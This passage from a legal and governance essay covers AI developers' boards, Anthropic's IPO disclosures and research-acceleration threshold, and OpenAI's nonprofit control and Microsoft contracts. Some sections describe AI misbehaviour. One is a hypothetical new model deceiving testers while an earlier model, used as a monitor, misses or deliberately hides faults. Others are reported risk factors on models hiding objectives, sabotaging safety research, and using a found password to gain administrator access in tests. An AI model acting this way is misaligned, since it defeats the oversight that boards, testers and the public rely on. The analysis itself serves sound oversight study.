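Finally, someone has to answer for errors. Mojica points out that AI has no professional licence to lose and can't give sworn assurances or face sanctions. A board can question investment bankers about a bad valuation and sometimes sue them, but software vendors usually limit their liability by contract. This is a good reason to keep directors responsible for the decision, but not to ignore a tool that works.

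So directors could plausibly have a duty to consult proven systems on narrow, repeated tasks, but not a duty to follow them. Even a duty to consult could make boards too quick to defer to the systems. If directors overruled a system and lost money, there would be a written record of the better advice they had rejected, whereas directors who followed it and lost money could say they had used the best tool available. The business judgment rule is supposed to remove the fear of liability that would make directors defer in this way.

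### When one model reports on another

The board of an AI developer may have to judge a new model's safety from reports that an earlier model wrote. Suppose testing the new model produces 100,000 transcripts, and the company has the earlier model read them and write the safety report. The earlier model catches 90% of problems of a known kind. Staff reread 2,000 of the transcripts it marked as safe and find nothing wrong. The head of safety then presents the report to the board.

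Now suppose that in 20 of the transcripts the new model deceives its testers in a way the earlier model can't recognise. Staff who reread 2% of the transcripts have only about a one in three chance of seeing any of the 20. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 14,000 transcripts, which at ten minutes each is more than a year's work for one person.

The 90% score is not reassuring, because it measures only known problems. A second review by another copy of the earlier model would add little. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of problems will both miss only 1%, but two copies of a model tend to miss the same problems. The new model may have the same blind spots, especially if the developer trained it on the earlier model's output. The earlier model's report would also look the same if that model had flawed aims of its own and was deliberately hiding faults.

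These directors would be fairly safe legally, because a responsible officer gave them the report and shareholders would have to show that the directors relied on it blindly. They would be much less safe if an employee had warned them that the earlier model had missed similar deception before. If they then approved the release without asking further questions, they would come close to the conscious disregard that makes directors liable under oversight law.

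A careful board would ask the head of safety which conclusions depend entirely on the earlier model. It could have testers plant unusual faults among the transcripts to see how many the earlier model catches, and have an outside evaluator or another developer's model read a sample. These checks help, but testers can plant only faults they have thought of. Reviewing the transcripts without AI isn't realistic, since one person would need about eight years to read all 100,000. The board could therefore be careless to refuse the earlier model's help, even though it couldn't fully verify the results.

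### AI expertise on boards

At least one director has to know enough about AI to ask those questions. The accounting firm EY found in 2025 that 40% of the Fortune 100, the 100 largest American companies by revenue, had assigned oversight of AI to a board committee, up from 11% a year earlier. The share that mentioned AI when describing their directors' qualifications rose from 26% to 44%, though such a mention can refer to anything from a research career to a short course.

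Formal changes are rarer across a wider range of companies. State of AI's *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*, an unsigned article that refers to 2026 voting guidelines, reports that 27% of boards have added AI to a committee's charter, although 88% of their companies use AI. The 27% appears to come from a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, so the share may be higher now.

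The D&O Diary summarises a memo warning that if a board adds an AI expert, the other directors may defer to the expert and stop learning about AI themselves. The memo also warns that anyone with enough expertise may have investments in AI companies or ties to vendors. At an AI developer, deference could be especially harmful if the expert had helped build the earlier model.

### Companies with no human managers

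The rule that directors must be human applies to corporations. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already offers a way around it through the limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose internal rules come mostly from a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member (owner).
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a particular program determines.
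3. The person transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The person withdraws, leaving a company with no members.

The program would not be a legal person, but through the company it could in effect own property, make contracts and sue. One objection is that many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern suggested that two such companies could own each other, so that each always had a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that courts would not read the statutes so literally. The law professor Lynn LoPucki thought the method would work and found that alarming, because criminals could use such companies and states competing for incorporation fees would be slow to stop them.

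In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expected AI to replace human directors first in subsidiaries with very limited functions. Much of company law exists to stop managers from serving themselves. They argued that if a program managed the company, the law would instead have to concentrate on the goal people set for it and on the harm it might do to outsiders.

An AI that ran a company solely for profit would be dangerous, because limited liability can make a gamble worthwhile for a subsidiary even when the expected harm to outsiders far exceeds the gain. A human director might refuse such a gamble out of conscience or fear of prison, but the AI would take it unless someone had built in a restraint.

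Strine proposes ignoring the subsidiary's limited liability. If a company without human managers causes harm through AI, liability should pass up the chain of ownership to a company that has human investors, a human board and enough money to pay. If no company in the chain has enough money, the individual investors should pay. This would work well for a subsidiary with a rich parent. But the kind of company Bayern describes has no human investors, and if two such companies own each other, the chain of ownership leads only back to them. For these companies, legislators would have to hold the founder liable, require insurance before the company starts trading, or refuse to recognise a company with no people in it.

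## What companies must tell investors

People who buy Anthropic's Class A shares can't outvote its founders, so their main protection is the choice of whether to buy. They base that choice largely on documents the company writes, whose contents are governed by federal securities law, not Delaware's company law. A company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and gives buyers the main part of it, the prospectus. After listing, it must report at regular intervals and within four business days of certain important events. OpenAI isn't listed and doesn't have to publish these reports, but the law still forbids it to deceive anyone who buys its shares privately.

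### When a fact is material

Most disclosure rules apply only to material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The US Supreme Court set this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute about what TSC should have told its shareholders before they voted on a sale to its largest shareholder. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected a looser test that covered anything an investor might care about, because it would lead companies afraid of lawsuits to bury shareholders in trivia.

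Materiality is harder to judge when an event may never happen. Basic, an industrial company, denied three times that it was in merger talks with Combustion Engineering, which then bought it for $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold for less after the denials sued Basic. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. A merger is such a large event that even an unlikely one can be material.

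Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and each year has a 1% chance of an event that would wipe it out:

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

The chance of at least one such event within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The danger lowers the company's value by more than $10 billion, because it recurs every year. If the company will pay out $40 billion next year, and investors want a return four percentage points above the growth rate of those payouts, they will value it at $40 billion ÷ 0.04, or $1 trillion. A 1% yearly chance of losing everything has roughly the same effect as raising the required return by one percentage point. Investors who learned of it would therefore pay about $40 billion ÷ 0.05, or $800 billion. That is a fifth less, so the risk is clearly material.

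The 1% figure has some basis. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimates a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within a decade. Spread evenly, that is slightly over 1% a year, although the estimate covers all AI, not only Anthropic's.

Before Anthropic filed, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would word the risk of human extinction. Extinction is an odd risk to disclose to investors, because selling their shares wouldn't help them when their cash and all their other investments would be worthless too. Investors can do more with a warning about a smaller disaster that would ruin one developer but leave the rest of the market intact.

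The formula also leaves out nearly all the harm to other people. Because of limited liability, shareholders in a $1 trillion company can lose at most $1 trillion. Suppose there is a 0.001% chance each year of a catastrophe that would wipe out the company and also cost everyone else $100 trillion. Shareholders' expected loss would be $10 million a year, which the company could reasonably treat as trivial. The expected loss to everyone else would be $1 billion a year, but securities law would generally not require the company to mention it.

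A public benefit corporation could be a partial exception. Its directors must weigh the interests of the people it affects, so a reasonable shareholder might want to know about harm to outsiders even when the harm costs the company nothing. That argument is untested, and a company could reply that "reasonable investor" has always meant someone interested in returns.

### Liability for false statements and omissions

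Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers in a public offering sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a false statement of material fact or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence, while its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability if they investigated with reasonable care.

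Damages cannot exceed the offering price, but the total can still be very high in a large offering. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares, which would cost about $68 billion at the final price of $83. Buyers must be able to trace their shares to the registration statement, which becomes difficult once older shares trade alongside them.

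Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers all purchases and sales of shares, including private sales. Claims under it are hard to win because plaintiffs must prove that the defendant lied or was reckless, that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable under the rule for a half-truth but not for a pure omission, where it says nothing on the subject. A developer that publishes an incomplete safety report therefore runs a legal risk that it could avoid by publishing no report.

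A safe harbour that Congress created in 1995 usually gives companies extra protection when they make predictions. Private plaintiffs can't win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, plaintiffs have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic couldn't claim it for a forecast about future models in its IPO prospectus, though it could for the same forecast in its first annual report. Judges may still find that specific warnings in a prospectus kept a prediction from misleading anyone.

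Companies can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. Shareholders alleged that it already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The federal appeals court that covers California let their claim proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

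### Exaggerated claims about AI

The SEC's AI cases have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated how much AI they used, a practice lawyers call AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges. Delphia had claimed it fed its clients' data into machine-learning models that picked investments, but it had not built that capability.

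Presto Automation, a listed company, sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders and claimed it removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found in January 2025 that people had helped with the vast majority of orders. It imposed no fine, partly because the company was short of money. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a private shopping app called Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million for an app that supposedly bought things automatically. According to prosecutors, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and contract workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

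Investigators could settle those cases by counting orders. They would find it much harder to disprove a developer's claim that its model is safe, because researchers disagree about how to measure safety.

The SEC has issued little guidance on AI, and most of it restates the general rules. In June 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the division that reviews company filings, said staff would look at whether a company explained what it meant by AI, described its own risks instead of generic ones, and had a reasonable basis for its claims. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee went further, with non-binding recommendations that companies define AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report its material effects on their operations and customers. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, preferred to rely on existing requirements rather than add new ones.

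### Anthropic's warnings

For years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with few consequences. The State of AI, in a commentary on the listing, argues that such warnings even helped the company's brand. Once the same warnings appeared in a prospectus, investors could sue over them.

Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk factors include existential risks to humanity, a concern that Anthropic acknowledges some of its own people share. Anthropic also warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The insurance warning is probably of more practical use to an investor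 than the one about humanity, because it indicates who would have to pay.

Several of the warnings concern misaligned models, which pursue aims or behave in ways that their developers didn't intend. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

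The risk factors on automated research are more closely tied to Anthropic's business plan. The company warned that because its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, a misaligned model could sabotage that work or plant vulnerabilities in the training of its successors. It also warned that it might lose visibility into some of its own processes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* that, in the first amendment to its filing, Anthropic added that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

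Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may give up profit for safety, but also that competition may prevail over safety. The cover describes the balance that a public benefit corporation's directors must strike. Inside, The Straits Times reports, Anthropic admits that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and stresses that it has to keep releasing models to stay competitive. It also warns that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. These warnings protect the company well against lawsuits in either case, but buyers learn little from them about which outcome is more likely.

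Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as a prosaic problem, and understates how much the company would pay for safety. On this reading, Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. Mills, by contrast, calls the prospectus's warnings the "wildest IPO risk factors in history".

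Both descriptions are fair, because Mills compares the filing with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compares it with what people at Anthropic believe. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A warning that AI "could" pose existential risks would be equally true if the chance were one in a million. The gap between the warning and Amodei's estimate probably has little legal effect, since his estimate was public and so part of the total mix of information. But someone who relied only on the warning would get a much milder impression of the risk than someone who had seen the estimate.

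Mowshowitz's point about the cost of safety may matter more to ordinary investors. An investor who thought Anthropic was a normal company might have been surprised on November 30, days after its listing, when Amodei announced a delay in training its next model.

### The threshold for accelerated research

The hardest fact for Anthropic to disclose was how much AI was speeding up its own research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls "a voluntary framework", includes a threshold for this acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

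A doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves would have to work:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If better methods alone are to double the overall pace, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour speeds up, it has to increase by the square of that figure, which is roughly four to nine times.
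3. Easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so keeping it up may take about ten times the labour.

These assumptions are rough, but Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar boost, about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic and did not see the confidential evidence.

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on that study, examining internal data on models, computing and staffing and interviewing about 15 employees. They found a pace about double the earlier one, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other developers' models. They tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

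In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had withheld from the public most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. The private version, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the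 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares throughout this period, and had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement in June.

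| Date in 2026 | What the public learned |
| --- | --- |
| August | Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Anthropic warned in its registration statement that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| November 2 | In its first amendment, Anthropic said this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold |
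| November 5 | METR published its assessment and its review of the August report |
| November 10 | In its second amendment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |
| November 17 | In its third amendment, Anthropic gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share |

One day before the second amendment, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected progress as well as what a single model can do.

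### What investors were owed

Section 11 applies to a registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, which in Anthropic's case was after November 17. By then, Anthropic had disclosed that it had met the threshold, and buyers had had at least a week to read about it. They have no section 11 claim over the October version, because nobody could buy shares under it. The November 2 amendment fixed the kind of problem at issue in the Facebook case, since Anthropic replaced a statement that something might happen with an admission that it had.

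The November 10 determination was easy to miss because the amendment that disclosed it also contained Anthropic's third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) was typical in leading with the loss. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Section 11 doesn't require a press release, but a company that considers a development important enough for its main safety policy could reasonably issue one.

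Anyone who traded Anthropic's shares privately between August and November would have to sue under Rule 10b-5. They could argue that "less than a factor of 2" was a half-truth if the company privately thought the factor might have passed 2. Sellers, like the plaintiffs in *Basic*, would probably have a better case than buyers, because faster research may make the shares more valuable. But they would need to show that they relied on a technical report and that Anthropic was at least reckless. Such a claim would probably fail, since most of the researchers involved doubted that the models had crossed the threshold by July.

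It is less clear whether the announcement told buyers enough. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court decision on section 11, an honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Investors could read Anthropic's statement as a cautious formality or as a forecast that progress would soon be several times faster, and these readings imply very different profits and dangers. Anthropic had some protection because it also said it was still assessing the data and that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. Even so, it could have given a rough range and date for the acceleration without revealing how its research works.

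### Secrecy for safety and equal information

Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be a good one. If rivals learned which uses of AI speed up research most, they might copy them, and every developer would have less time to make its models safe. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't judge how much of the secrecy serves safety without seeing the redacted evidence.

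Securities law has no general exception for facts that are dangerous to publish. Companies can black out parts of the contracts they file with the SEC, but only if those parts are not material. If a company can't make its prospectus accurate without revealing something dangerous, it is supposed to postpone the sale of its securities. This conflict is rare, because the law seldom requires companies to disclose research data itself, and a company can usually state a conclusion without publishing the method behind it.

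The law is mainly meant to stop people with private information from trading on it, not to give everyone the same information. Anthropic's employees know how much faster they work with the newest internal models, but they can't legally trade on that knowledge while it is material and secret. Now that the company is listed, it also can't give such information to selected investors unless they promise to keep it confidential. Ordinary shareholders can submit proposals asking for more information, but the founders can vote those proposals down.

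The SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks is a useful template. A listed company must report a material attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but it can leave out technical details that would make the damage harder to repair. The US attorney general can delay the report if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. If a developer discovered that its new model could break into software that most banks use, a similar rule would let it tell investors that it had found a serious danger and would postpone the release, without naming the software or describing the flaw. An official, not the company, would decide whether even that was too dangerous to publish.

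Outside evaluators can also narrow the gap. For its November study, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the study's conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that forecasts for future models exist. METR had less protection in October, when it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, although it made no redactions.

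One such review, METR (2026), found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A regulator could go further and read the unredacted evidence itself. SEC staff can already ask a company for supporting material in confidence, but most are lawyers and accountants who would need technical help to assess it.

Anthropic could have disclosed some of the missing information with almost no loss of secrecy. If it had written "roughly 2" instead of "less than 2" in August, investors would have had a much better idea of how close the threshold was, and rivals would have learned nothing about how to reach it.

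## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and sold investors stakes in it with capped returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the group.

Investors in the for-profit arm had a claim on its profits but no say in who ran it. The operating agreement advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and most of them could not own a stake in the company.

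Nonprofit control dealt with the usual problem that the people who choose directors profit from risks that others bear. But it also meant that hardly anyone could replace a bad board, because the directors chose their own successors and the main outsiders who could challenge them in court were the state attorneys general who supervise charities.

The bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director in writing, without a meeting or warning. Three directors left during 2023, leaving six: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever later testified, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting until most directors were not obviously Altman's friends.

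### Five days in November 2023

At about noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17, the board told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive. He had five to ten minutes' notice, and Microsoft had little more. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship, and he and three senior researchers resigned from the company that day.

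By Saturday, Microsoft and other investors were pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign but missed the deadline.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati and other executives wanted a new board. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. They also approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he refused.

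Microsoft announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. OpenAI's staff threatened in an open letter to follow them unless the board resigned, and 745 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday, November 22. He and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers.

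### Why the board lost

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. No investor could outvote them, they did not have to show that dismissing him would be good for profits, and no court ordered them to take him back.

But the directors could not keep what made the company valuable. OpenAI depended on researchers who could resign, on models that Microsoft already had a licence to use, and on computers that Microsoft supplied. Nadella said in an interview at the time that Microsoft had all the rights and abilities it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. If the staff had moved, the nonprofit would have controlled very little and the same people would have built the same technology at an ordinary company, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in.

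Employees had money at stake as well. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares to Thrive might have ended up with nothing. Toner reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible statement of a nonprofit director's duty, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose savings were in the company.

The directors also made their own position worse. They did not explain what Altman had been dishonest about, and they had no permanent successor ready. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without evidence. A better-prepared board might have won, so the episode does not prove that a nonprofit cannot dismiss a popular chief executive.

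The law firm WilmerHale completed the investigation in March 2024. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to Stokel-Walker, the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. OpenAI never released a written report, which makes the finding hard to assess.

Toner gave a different emphasis in May 2024, saying that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's formal safety processes and had not disclosed that he owned its start-up fund. In April 2026 The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board, in which they accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, particularly about safety. These accounts can be reconciled with the review, because a board that cannot believe what its chief executive says about safety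 cannot oversee it, whatever the board thinks of the latest model.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI next proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Under its original plan, the nonprofit would mostly have given away money while the company ran itself. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They could influence the plan because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

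OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. On October 28 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, a stake that OpenAI (2025) valued at roughly $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Sales of new shares have since reduced the Foundation and Microsoft to less than a quarter each.

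**Control of the board.** The Foundation holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although neither attorney general says that only the Foundation can do so. If other shareholders can also remove a director, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) lists decisions the company cannot make without the Foundation's written approval. They include changing the mission, selling the company or its main assets, and creating most other kinds of shares that vote for directors. The Foundation has these rights as long as it keeps its Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

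**Safety decisions.** On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This is much stricter than the balancing that Delaware requires of an ordinary PBC's directors, who may weigh what a safety delay would cost shareholders.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to decide whether an issue concerns safety, and a price cut or a new data centre may affect safety only indirectly. Second, directors can still take money into account by arguing that it serves the mission. They might say that OpenAI must release a model now because the revenue will keep it ahead of less careful rivals, which would be good for humanity. OpenAI's directors have a reason to argue this way, just as directors of an ordinary company have a reason to defend safety in commercial terms.

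### The Safety and Security Committee

A committee of the Foundation's board oversees OpenAI's safety work. It reviews how the company develops and releases models, and can require it to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security.

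Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of its board and committees and receives the same information as its directors. This at least reduces the danger that managers withhold information from the committee.

The power to halt one release may be more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the board used in 2023. The committee can halt a release without accusing anyone of dishonesty or finding a new chief executive. Employees are less likely to resign over a three-month delay than over the loss of a leader they admire. Microsoft would also find it harder than in 2023 to absorb OpenAI's staff, which has grown to about 4,500 people.

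But the committee has to be willing to act. Altman normally makes the release decision, so in practice a model may be released unless the committee objects. Its members also depend on the company's staff for most of what they know about a model.

### Two boards with many of the same members

When the new structure took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. The other members of the safety committee therefore sat on both boards, and had to help run a business that needed enormous amounts of capital while also being ready to stop it.

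Both attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to reduce the overlap between the two boards. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he counts as the second director under Delaware's requirement. California's memorandum refers to one "current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to Kolter. That could mean someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, in which case Christiano's appointment would not meet California's requirement.

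Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties, so that they put the mission above private interests. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, but the company's board decides who qualifies as independent.

Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that other experts saw many ways the company could end up in charge. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever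 imposed its values on the company. The closest thing to a counterexample is perhaps the dismissal of Altman, which lasted less than a week.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

California's memorandum is a contract. If OpenAI breaks it, the attorney general can sue in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The attorney general must have 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to:

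- a change of control of the company
- a change to its mission
- a significant reduction in the rights of the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The state can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense. Its lawyers can also meet senior managers every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's PBC statute requires.

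The right to notice does not let the attorney general veto a sale of the company. An attorney general who objected would have 21 days to persuade the Foundation or prepare to go to court. The memorandum sets no fines, and members of the public cannot enforce it. Delaware's attorney general has a right to advance notice of significant governance changes and can use general charity law against directors who neglect the mission.

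Neither attorney general approves individual models. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the safety committee's powers, but if the committee never used them, OpenAI would have nothing to report. The conditions therefore protect the structure much better than they protect the quality of decisions made within it.

### The AGI clauses in Microsoft's contracts

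For several years, Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI contained another safeguard. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and the licence held by Microsoft, the largest investor, would not cover it.

The clause gave both companies bad incentives, because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it for as long as possible. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows how the terms changed. The $100 billion profit test that the companies reportedly adopted in 2023 was based on the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive under the profit cap, so OpenAI would in effect reach AGI once it could pay those investors in full.

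| Date of terms | Who or what would decide that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Microsoft's licence, which excluded AGI |
| 2023, as reported | A test of whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's licence |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to confirmation by an independent expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods |
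| April 2026 | Nobody | Apparently nothing |

The October 2025 terms already made AGI less important. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI built after reaching AGI. Its right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

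The panel's decision would still have been worth a lot of money. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which comes to $10 billion a year on revenue of $50 billion. These payments would have ended once the panel confirmed AGI, although OpenAI could have spread any already due over a longer period.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft announced terms with fixed dates. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The announcement does not mention AGI.

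The new terms remove the reason to argue over the definition of AGI and make OpenAI easier for investors to value. But reaching AGI would no longer shift any power from Microsoft to the nonprofit Foundation, which now has to rely on its control of the company's board.

### Musk v. OpenAI

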